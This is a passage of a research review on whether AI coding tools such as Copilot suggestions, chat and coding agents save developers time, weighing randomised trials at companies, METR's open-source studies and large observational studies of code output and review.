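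Everyone finished with the graphical editor, with or without the request box, but only nine people finished with Copilot's chat. The median time was 5 minutes 17 seconds with the editor alone and 7 minutes 11 seconds with the box added. The confidence interval for the typical difference runs from about two minutes faster with both to seven and a half minutes slower. Workload was about the same with or without the box, and roughly twice as high with Copilot's chat.

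When participants had both the graphical editor and written requests, they made only 6% of their edits through requests. Most already knew how to make a change by hand, and one said that describing it in words didn't feel faster. They used requests mainly for repetitive edits or when they couldn't find the right control. Adding a less useful tool to a good one may therefore save no time but do little harm, because people can ignore it. But adding the graphical editor to written requests helped a lot, so whether having both saves time depends on which single tool it is compared with. Clicking on a map is very different from accepting a line of code, so the result is only a parallel for Copilot.

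### Choosing one type in advance

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues advise developers to choose an interaction type before they start and to avoid switching. Their extended paper offers three questions to guide the choice:

- Is the task mainly coding?
- How much of the codebase does the model need to know?
- Does the developer need an explanation?

The answers lead to the rule of thumb from the interview, which is to use suggestions for simple coding and chat for most other work. The paper also gives boilerplate, documentation and tests as examples of tasks that suit suggestions.

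The rule is a sensible starting point because it fits the effort each tool requires, but its advice to use suggestions for tests is doubtful. Unit tests had the lowest odds of completion of any kind of task in the study, and chat alone was the only interaction type associated with higher odds of completion. The study doesn't show whether chat helped with tests in particular, so these results are a reason to doubt the advice but don't prove it wrong.

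The advice to avoid switching has much weaker support. It assumes that switching caused the smaller saving, which the study can't show. If developers mostly switch because something has failed, sticking to the original choice could take them longer. In the example where chat fails after 150 seconds, the developer who switches finishes two minutes sooner than the one who carries on without help. Developers also can't always answer the three questions beforehand, because they often notice a missing explanation or a distant piece of relevant code only after the first attempt. Until there is better evidence, a more reasonable rule is to start with the type that seems to fit and switch when it stops helping.

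Researchers could easily test the advice by giving every developer both tools, showing a random half the three questions and the advice against switching, and comparing how long the two halves take. Participants in the SAP study didn't receive this advice before their tasks, so its effect on their speed is unknown.

### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test of whether using both saves more time would turn suggestions on or off at random for each task, and separately do the same for chat, giving four conditions: neither, suggestions only, chat only, and both. Every developer would work in all four, doing different tasks of each kind in each condition. All should be coding tasks, and some should involve an existing project large enough for chat's wider view of the code to matter.

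*b*<sub>S</sub>, *b*<sub>C</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> are the log savings in task time from suggestions, chat and both together, each compared with using neither. If *b*<sub>B</sub> equals *b*<sub>S</sub> + *b*<sub>C</sub>, the savings compound, so two tools that each save 30% would together save 51%. If *b*<sub>B</sub> only equals the larger of the other two, adding the second tool saves no more time. If it is smaller than that, tasks take longer with both tools than with the better one alone. The experiment would measure the combined effect of overlap between the tools and time lost switching between them, but only the last result would show that switching loses more time than the second tool saves.

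The analysis has to count each task under its assigned condition, so a task with both tools switched on belongs in the "both" condition even if the developer never opened the chat window. Moving it to "suggestions only" afterwards would let developers' choices affect the comparison again. GitHub's *Inside the research* points out that participants in such trials also have to keep to their assignment, so the researchers would have to block other assistants, including chatbots in the browser. Workload ratings and the number of prompts are worth recording, but the main estimate should leave them out because the assignment affects them.

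Such an experiment would have to be larger than the SAP study. If the log of task time still has a standard deviation of 0.5 after adjusting for the person and the task, each condition needs about 100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting an 18% difference between using both tools and using one. Fifty developers could provide enough tasks by doing eight each. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 350 tasks per condition, more than the SAP study had in total.

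The condition with both tools would also show how misleading it is to compare tasks by the tools developers chose to use. Researchers could label each task in that condition by what the developer actually used, as Brandebusemeyer and colleagues did. If tasks with combined use look slow, but the condition as a whole is at least as fast as the conditions with either tool alone, then the developers' choices are creating the apparent loss of time.

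A variation would test whether switching tools helps. Every developer starts with one tool and can ask for the other at any time, and the software grants half of these requests at random. Everyone who asks feels that the first tool is no longer enough, so those who get the second tool and those who don't face equally difficult situations. If those who get it finish sooner, switching helps when developers want to do it.

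## Trials on longer tasks and developers' own work

Tasks in the SAP study took about six minutes, but professional work usually comes in larger pieces, often in code the developer has known for years. When researchers set tasks of an hour or more in unfamiliar code, developers still tended to do better with AI. The results conflict for developers' own work. At three companies, developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, but in early 2025 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The company trials mainly tested suggestions. In the other trials, developers could mix suggestions, chat and sometimes agents, so the results don't show which of these helped or hurt.

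### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials that companies ran to decide whether to adopt Copilot. After exclusions, the data cover 4,867 developers: 1,521 at Microsoft, 316 at the consulting firm Accenture and 3,030 at an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of its participants in September 2022 and to the rest the following April. Accenture ran its trial from July to December 2023. The manufacturer invited everyone in random order over about six weeks in autumn 2023.

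These trials tested suggestions. However, the Accenture data run to March 2024, after chat had become generally available, so chat may have contributed a little to Accenture's result.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. To keep developers' own choices from affecting the result, Cui and colleagues compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who didn't, then scaled up the difference to account for those who hadn't accepted. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests. Judging by the published estimates, the gap in Copilot use between the two groups averaged only about 18 percentage points over those weeks, so the implied effect on users was 22%. The main estimate uses the same approach but gives more weight to the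 weeks when the gap was widest.

This method assumes that an offer changes a developer's output only if the developer accepts it. It also scales up the noise along with the effect, so the results are imprecise even with thousands of participants.

| Company | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% |
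| Accenture | +17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% |
| Manufacturer | +54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | +26.1% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% |

The combined increase of 26% is an average weighted towards the more precise estimates, with Microsoft's given about 64% of the weight. It leaves out an earlier Accenture trial, which had incomplete records of Copilot use and was abandoned after the company laid off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the combined increase to 21%. The average also gives extra weight to weeks when the gap in Copilot use between the two groups was wide. Without that weighting, the combined increase is 19% and no longer statistically significant. Copilot probably did increase the number of pull requests, but the increase could be much smaller than 26%.

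Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, and nobody registered an analysis plan before the trials began. That matters because the result depends partly on choices such as the weighting.

### Why more pull requests does not mean shorter tasks

Developers decide how much work goes into a pull request, and splitting one change into two doubles the count without saving any time. Cui and colleagues argue that company conventions keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. At Microsoft, the estimated increase was 27% for pull requests but 18% for commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. This difference could mean that pull requests became slightly smaller, or it could be due to chance.

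Even if pull requests stayed the same size, their number doesn't show how long each task took. If developers spent as many hours coding as before, 26% more pull requests would mean each took about 21% less time. But they may have spent more or fewer hours coding. Suppose a developer codes for 20 hours a week and Copilot saves four of them. The developer will complete 25% more pull requests if those four hours go to more coding, but no more than before if they go to meetings, even though Copilot has shortened the tasks equally in both cases.

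The only duration in the Microsoft data is the time from opening a pull request to merging it into the main code. It averaged 22 hours before the trial and fell by an estimated 7%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. It doesn't measure how long the task took, because it starts when the developer submits the work and consists largely of waiting for colleagues to review it.

Code quality may have improved at Microsoft and declined at Accenture. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, developers compiled their code almost twice as often with Copilot, but the success rate fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether it worked.

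Newer and more junior developers seemed to benefit more. Among Microsoft developers who had been at the company for less than the median time, Copilot users completed 39% more pull requests, compared with 13% more among longer-serving developers (p = 0.21 for the difference). The increase was 40% in junior positions and 7% in senior ones (p = 0.13). Commits and builds followed the same pattern, but none of the differences was significant. There is firmer evidence that newer employees were more likely to try Copilot. By the end of the data collection, 82% of them had used it, compared with 72% of longer-serving colleagues.

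### A feature that took hours

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) timed developers on a larger assigned task between October 2024 and January 2025. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked remotely on a Java recipe application of about 2,500 lines. In the first phase, some participants added a feature with AI and others without it. In the second, new participants extended the resulting code without AI.

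In the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for participants with AI than for those without it (p = 0.003). Participants with AI could use any assistant. Of the 39 solutions written with AI, 21 involved Copilot, 13 ChatGPT and 9 Cursor, as some participants used several. The researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent, though some participants had AI write large parts of the code.

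The 30.7% saving comes from the first phase of Borg and colleagues' study, which was not randomised. They randomised only the second phase because they mainly wanted to know whether code written with AI is harder to change later. In the first phase, they gave AI to volunteers who already used it and liked it. This group included more Java beginners than the other group, which would make the saving look too small. After adjusting for Java skill and AI habits, the researchers estimated that habitual users saved about 56%, with a 95% credible interval from 31% to 77%. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) The groups may also have differed in ways that the questionnaire didn't measure, and the adjustment cannot correct for those differences.

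The times are rough. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers asked them to estimate their working time to the nearest half hour. Only about a third of the people invited to the first phase submitted working code, and the researchers left everyone else out of the analysis.

Participants' comments suggest that some of the time saving came before they wrote any code. Many were experienced programmers who rarely worked with Java or with Spring Boot, the framework the application used. Several said that AI helped them get started, and two used it only to get familiar with the project before writing the feature by hand. Only one of the 25 comments about trouble setting up the project came from an AI user, although about a quarter of all participants used AI.

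In the second phase, 75 developers extended the code. The median time was 136 minutes for code from someone who had used AI and 173 minutes for code from someone who hadn't (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more with the AI users' code. The finished code scored about the same on CodeHealth, a quality measure sold by the lead author's employer, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10. Automated tests covered a median of 70% of the lines in both groups. There is no sign that saving time in the first phase slowed the next developer, though a delay of half an hour would still be compatible with the data.

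The amount of code could still cause problems in the longer term. Four of the AI solutions added more than 2,000 lines each, and one added 10,788, mostly comments, tests and a bundled library. Nobody without AI added more than 660. One extra feature is too little work to show whether such additions slow a project down over several years.

### Tasks of up to 75 minutes

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues did randomise the use of AI in *More Code, Less Understanding?* (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2026). Each of the 69 participants worked on one task with AI and another without, in random order, spending up to 75 minutes on each. For the AI task, they had Copilot in the editor and could also use ChatGPT or any other assistant. The team did not log which tools participants used or how. Only 14 participants were professional developers, while 47 were students and eight were researchers.

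The professionals wrote a program to manage a gift list and added four features to a 113-line Snake game. The researchers chose tasks that language models handle well because they wanted to find out whether people understand code less well when AI has helped a lot.

The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 100 according to how many of the required functions worked. The median score was 84 with AI and 35 without. After adjustment for the task, the session and the participant's background, AI added 43 points (95% confidence interval 36 to 50). This estimate may be slightly low, because the researchers excluded eight people who had written too little code to be asked about, and such people would probably have scored especially badly without AI.

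The effect on time is less certain. Among the 53 participants with usable time records, the median time was 43 minutes with AI and 63 without. In the main model, participants took 36% less time with AI (confidence interval 14% to 52%). But when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between the two sessions, participants took an estimated 21% less time with AI in the first session, with an interval from 47% less to 20% more. An analysis of the first session alone also found no significant effect (p = 0.719). Martin-Lopez and colleagues therefore draw no strong conclusion about speed.

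That caution is reasonable, but AI may still have saved time. The first session contains only half the data, so its estimate is less precise, and the difference between sessions was not significant (p = 0.142). Time is also a poor measure here because participants could stop with the work unfinished. Those with AI typically delivered more than twice as much without taking longer, so they would probably have finished a fixed amount of work sooner.

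However, participants understood their code somewhat less well after working with AI. After each task, they answered questions about their own code. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them. Participants could look at the code but not use AI or search the web. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% after working with AI and 100% after working without it. In the adjusted model, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1 to 11). The researchers didn't test whether this slows developers down when they later fix or extend the code.

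### Experienced developers in their own projects

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) let developers bring their own work. The trial ran from February to June 2025 at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its 16 participants had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code. They had strict standards for new contributions.

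Developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. This order kept developers from choosing easier tasks for one condition or redefining a task after learning its assignment. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, including any changes that reviewers requested. Developers reported their own times, and the researchers used screen recordings to check how they worked. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

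Developers mainly used Cursor, not Copilot, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and they used Cursor's chat or agent on most of those tasks. On the other tasks, they could not use any AI, including Copilot's suggestions. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to all the AI tools available at the time.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder according to the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

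Before the study, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%, although it had slowed them down. Economists who read a description of the trial predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, which may explain why they kept using it.

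The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead wrote requests, waited for output and reviewed it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's proposals. Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took about 9% of the time and waiting about 4%, so neither alone can account for the whole slowdown.

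In the formula for chat, *W* was small for these developers because they already knew where a change belonged and how to make it. Their *p* was low and their *E* was high because the model lacked the project's unwritten rules and the code had to satisfy demanding reviewers. One developer said the model had no information about an unusual backwards-compatibility case that made a particular line necessary. Explaining such things in a request also takes time.

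Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely to have contributed: developers' overoptimism, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable AI output, and information about the project that the AI lacked. The evidence was mixed or absent for ten causes and pointed against the other six.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down by a similar amount to the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial can't rule out that much more practice would help. Some developers said that taking part made them use AI more than was sensible, but those who reported using it as normal were also slower with it.

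### The follow-up with newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. Chance again decided which tasks developers could do with AI, but many now used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) published two estimates in February:

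- The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more.
- The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither estimate shows a clear saving, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. METR considers both unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, even though they could choose their own tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

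Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to tasks that developers submit. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer needs for a third of their tasks and save no time on the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it would save 17% of the developer's time overall. But if the developer withholds the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will show no saving. That result would be correct only for the tasks the developer submitted.

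Lower pay probably made recruitment harder as well. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so working without AI became less attractive just as developers came to expect more from AI. Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers tended to abandon the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too low, and the estimated time saved would be too small.

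Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on another task while they waited for an agent to finish. If they count the waiting time towards the agent's task, AI looks slower than it is. If they count only the time spent giving instructions and checking the result, they measure their own effort but not how long the task took to finish. Developers said they had trouble keeping track.

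METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the time saved and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That is reasonable, but the trial can't show by how much. Better experiments could use shorter, more intensive sessions with higher pay, or return to fixed tasks that developers can't withhold.

Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure in an economic model and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. The model has no comparison group, so the estimate doesn't settle how much time AI saves on a given task.

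### What could explain the different results

| Trial | Tools | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot suggestions, 2022–2023 | Ordinary work at three companies | 26% more pull requests |
| Borg and colleagues | Any assistant, late 2024 | Set task of several hours, unfamiliar code | 31% less median time, not randomised |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Copilot and any other assistant | Set tasks of up to 75 minutes, new or unfamiliar code | 43 points more complete, effect on time uncertain |
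| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor, early 2025 | Own tasks of about two hours, familiar code | 19% more time |
| METR | Any tools, including agents, from August 2025 | Own tasks, mostly familiar code | 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, both unreliable |

Task length alone doesn't explain the results. Developers in Peng and colleagues' trial took almost three hours to write a web server without Copilot, and engineers in the Google trial worked for about an hour and a half. In both trials, developers with AI were faster. Developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI on tasks of similar length. AI can therefore save time on tasks much longer than six-minute exercises, at least when the task is new to the developer and has a clear endpoint.

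Familiarity with the code is a better explanation. In the second half of their trial, Becker and colleagues asked developers to rate each task before they knew whether they could use AI. The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind they knew well and on those they could do without looking anything up. On an unfamiliar task, one developer estimated that AI had saved three hours. The comments in Borg and colleagues' trial also fit this explanation, as does the idea from Barke and colleagues' study that there is more time to save in exploration than in acceleration. But Becker and colleagues did not assign familiarity at random, and they warn that their trial was too small to compare groups of tasks reliably.

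The follow-up also shows that familiarity doesn't necessarily lead to a slowdown. The returning developers knew their projects at least as well as before, yet AI reduced their time by an estimated 18%, compared with an estimated 19% increase for the original group. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. However, only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the tasks had changed. Better tools are the most likely reason for the difference, because holding back the tasks best suited to AI would have made AI look less helpful in the second estimate. More practice with AI could have produced the same change.

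The effect of experience is harder to judge because researchers define experience differently. A new employee at Microsoft may be a veteran programmer who doesn't yet know the company's code. The larger gains among newer staff in Cui and colleagues' data could therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the code as much as lack of skill. Other trials don't show a consistent advantage for beginners. In Martin-Lopez and colleagues' trial, professionals gained more than undergraduates, but the two groups had different tasks. Borg and colleagues note that senior engineers at Google were faster with AI than junior ones. The evidence so far gives better reason to expect time savings for developers new to a codebase than for those new to programming.

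Quality standards may also affect how long tasks take. Set tasks usually end when the code works. In METR's first trial, developers also had to satisfy reviewers who expected documentation, tests and a consistent style, which code from early 2025 models often lacked. This fits how much cleaning up developers reported, but nobody has varied the standard at random to measure how much time it adds.

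Copilot users completed more pull requests with the suggestions of 2022, whereas developers in early 2025 took longer with much stronger models than without AI. Those trials differed in their people, projects and measures, so the contrast doesn't show that the older tool was better, or that suggestions save more time than chat or agents. METR's two trials come closest to comparing tools over time, but the developers' growing dependence on AI obscured the result.

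## What agents change

In a small 2025 experiment that compared Copilot with a coding agent, developers using the agent spent half as much time on a task but didn't finish it any sooner. Studies that follow developers and companies for months find that agents greatly increase the amount of code written but increase finished software much less, partly because people still have to review the code. These studies measure the effect of adding a tool to a developer's work, so they don't show whether to use suggestions and chat in the same task.

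### Active time and elapsed time

A developer using suggestions or chat is busy for nearly the whole task. With an agent, the developer writes an instruction, waits or does something else while the agent runs, and then reviews the result. If something is wrong, the developer sends a correction and waits again, or fixes it by hand.

Active time counts only the minutes in which the developer works on the task. Elapsed time runs from the start of the task to its end, so it is the same as task duration. With the symbols from the chat formula,

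active time = *n* × (*Q* + *R*) + *E*

elapsed time = active time + *n* × (*L* + *D*)

In each of *n* rounds, *Q* is the developer's writing time and *R* is the reviewing time. The wait, *L*, is now the agent's running time, and *E* covers only final repairs by hand. The new term, *D*, is the delay between the agent finishing and the developer coming back to look.

Suppose a bug fix takes 40 minutes with chat, all of it active work. With an agent, the developer needs two rounds, each with 4 minutes of writing, 13 minutes of running and 5 minutes of review, and then spends 2 minutes on repairs. Active time falls by half, to 20 minutes, but elapsed time rises to 46. If the developer gets busy with something else and returns ten minutes late after each run, the fix takes 66 minutes.

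A developer who does equally useful work while the agent runs could get through up to twice as many such fixes in a day, but one who watches it run loses six minutes on each. Elapsed time also matters to anyone waiting for the fix, whatever the developer does in the meantime.

Timing a task from start to finish doesn't by itself separate the two. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) timed industrial developers from the start of a task until they reported being finished. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) timed ten experienced developers, all using Copilot, until their code passed the required tests. Either method would give 46 minutes for the bug fix. METR found that separating the two is even harder when developers run several agents at once.

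### Copilot and an agent, used by the same people

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of time. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked with Copilot and with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Three quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. All used Copilot at least once a week, and none had used a coding agent before. Three of the four authors worked at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

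Participants had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three types of task, and the person did a task of that type with each tool:

- **Data analysis:** collect data from the web and analyse it. One task asked for at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and for the best time of year to sell.
- **New feature:** add a function to a large existing project.
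- **Bug fix:** repair a fault in such a project. One fault made a program crash when the commands in a data file were in lower case.

The researchers chose problems that agents had failed to solve alone in earlier tests, so participants had to do more than pass the instructions to an agent.

Participants solved 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02). Judging from the standard errors, each person appears to have done one task with each tool, which would mean 12 correct solutions with OpenHands and 5 with Copilot.

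| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own time | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Including the agent's running time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Developers spent half as much of their own time on the task when they used the agent (p = 0.01), but the whole task took about as long. The p-value may be too low. A simple comparison based on the published standard errors gives about 0.07, though the researchers may have adjusted for differences between the problems, which could explain the gap.

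The 12.5 minutes is probably too low. Chen and colleagues counted the whole session for Copilot, but for OpenHands they counted only the time between the agent's last action before each message and its first action afterwards. That would leave out time spent watching the agent work and any final check after the last message.

Another problem is that the average times include only correct solutions, so they compare different people and partly different tasks. For example, nobody solved either data-analysis problem with Copilot, but some people did with OpenHands. If those problems took longer than the others, they raised OpenHands' average and made its advantage look smaller.

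Much of the saving came from work other than writing code. With Copilot, participants had to install the right software versions and run the program themselves, and one said setup alone took about eight minutes. With OpenHands, they rarely had to mention setup, and they often asked the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed. Participants pasted the task description into both tools. With Copilot, they generated most of the code through chat and made little use of suggestions. Copilot's chat panel also offered an agent mode, so the two conditions may have overlapped a little.

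Participants found OpenHands less mentally demanding, and said it let them do things they couldn't have done before. But 55% understood Copilot's output better. One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another had not expected ten new files of more than a thousand lines each. Some complained about waiting, and one described "just kind of sitting there". Most would not have switched from Copilot to OpenHands, although this was their first experience with an agent and they might have changed their minds with practice.

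### Experiments from 2026

In a trial with computer science students, an agent saved time on the first task, but its users understood their code less well. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned the students to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, with either an agent or a chatbot. Participants had up to 50 minutes, and the analysis covers 54 of them. Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the code directly, while the chatbot couldn't see the code and gave only general examples of up to five lines.

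Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They sent an average of 5.8 requests, compared with 11.6 for students with the chatbot. This is weak evidence of how an agent compares with Copilot's chat, because the researchers restricted the chatbot so that its users would have to write most of their own code. Copilot's chat can usually see the open file and write whole functions.

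Everyone then answered twelve questions about the code they had just submitted, mostly without seeing it. The agent group scored much lower (p < 0.002). Within that group, students who pasted in the task description or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, probably because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first version was equally good, the agent group did worse. That comparison is less reliable than the randomized one, because the agent affected how good the first version was. Still, it suggests that a larger *E* could later offset some of the time saved at first, when the developer has to change code by hand.

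In August 2026, Bennett and colleagues registered a much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, with 6,806 employees of an IT services firm based in India. They randomly assigned 849 to work without AI, 2,977 to use Copilot with only Claude Haiku, the weaker option, and 2,980 to use Copilot with a choice of stronger Claude models. The registration restricts which models each Copilot group can use but mentions no limit on agents. More than a third of the participants work in roles such as sales and don't normally write code, and all of these non-coders are in the Copilot groups.

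Each person gets two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven tasks in each. One block presents the requirements as exact specifications, while the other scatters the same requirements through an interview with a non-technical person. The interview format should raise *Q*, because the developer has to work out what to ask for before an agent can start. Most experiments skip this step by giving participants a finished description to paste.

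The registry entry contains no results, and the main outcome will be the share of requirements met, so the trial won't directly measure time saved. The researchers also removed tasks that the best available model solved at the first attempt. Like the choice of problems in the OpenHands experiment, this makes the trial a good test of what people add, but it leaves out the tasks on which an agent would probably save the most time.

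### Much more code, slightly more software

Most of the large-scale evidence on agents comes from observational studies, in which developers or companies chose when to adopt a tool. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang, economists at MIT and the Wharton School, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, partly with confidential usage data from Microsoft. They compared each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier. The table shows the estimated change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

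| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion (Copilot in 2022) | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | not estimated |
| Published total | +1,630% | +180% | +150% | +30% |

Interactive agents, such as Copilot's agent mode or Claude Code, work while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as Copilot's cloud agent, work on their own and submit a pull request. They have no separate estimate because they can't themselves publish a release, which is a numbered version of a program that its developers make available for others to use.

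The totals are sums of separate estimates. The 36% for autocompletion comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the figures for agents come from people who adopted them in 2025. The researchers did not observe the same people's output rising by 36%, then by a further 109%, and then by 34%. Adding the figures also assumes that agents don't replace any of the benefit of autocompletion.

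The estimates are smaller for Copilot's own agent mode than for interactive agents in general. Commits rose by 43%. Releases rose by 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer to 17% more. Developers who adopted Claude Code increased their commits by 199%, but they may have been different kinds of developers to begin with.

The averages also give a person who rarely commits code as much weight as one who commits daily. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter, who averaged less than one a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who averaged about 21. For the most active quarter, the increases from all three kinds of tool add up to about 90%, half the headline figure. This lower figure is probably a better guide for full-time professionals, although the data cover only public projects and much professional work is private.

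Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting increase in commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a 23% increase. Even if all of that 23% came from busy periods, about half of the 43% increase for Copilot's agent mode would remain.

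The effect of agents may also have grown since. Among the first adopters of Claude Code, the increase in commits shrank at first, then grew sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Autocompletion showed no such growth in 2022, when its underlying model stayed the same.

The researchers explain the gap between code and releases with a model in which each stage of the work needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and people put in no more effort, output at the next stage grows by

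*G* = (0.75 × *A*<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponents reflect an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocompletion multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula predicts 55% more files changed, compared with a measured increase of 51%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%, because the first term would vanish and leave 0.25<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 1.59. When applied in turn to commits, pull requests, projects and releases, the formula predicts 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%.

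The formula fits the results well, but this doesn't prove the explanation, because the researchers chose its two numbers to match those same results. Part of the gap may have simpler causes. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count, and developers could put more into each release without publishing more often.

### Code waiting for review

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a human bottleneck. It uses data on code changes, calendars and task-tracking systems at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if the firms would otherwise have developed alike.

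| After the firm adopted | Lines added | Commits | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | +12% | +9% | +5% |
| Agents | +30% | +20% | +23% |

All three increases for agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits was. The estimates are much lower than those from GitHub, partly because they cover everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools.

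Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of tasks or larger projects that firms completed after adopting agents. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks could have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average predicted time had changed.

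After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Some of the work had therefore moved from the person who submits the code to the person who checks it. In the bug-fix example, the developer saves 20 minutes of active time. If a colleague needs 15 more minutes to review the agent's code, the team saves only five, and the fix may wait in a longer queue before anyone looks at it. An experiment that stops timing when the code passes its tests would not measure the added review, revision and waiting time.

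### Several tools over months, or two in one task

In the SAP study, tasks with both suggestions and chat showed a smaller time saving than tasks with only one of them, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This is compatible with the 180% increase in commits from three kinds of tool in the GitHub study, because the SAP estimate is for minutes spent on one short task, while the GitHub estimates are for a developer's weekly output months after adopting a tool. The GitHub study also did not include chat as a separate category, and a developer could contribute to its totals without ever using two tools on the same task.

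Developers who have both suggestions and an agent can save more time than those who have only one, even if using both on the same task saves nothing extra. Suppose half of a developer's working time goes to small edits, where suggestions save 30% and an agent saves nothing. The other half goes to larger changes, where an agent saves 30% and suggestions save nothing. Either tool alone would save 15% of the developer's total time. Having both would save 30%, because the developer could pick the right tool for each task.

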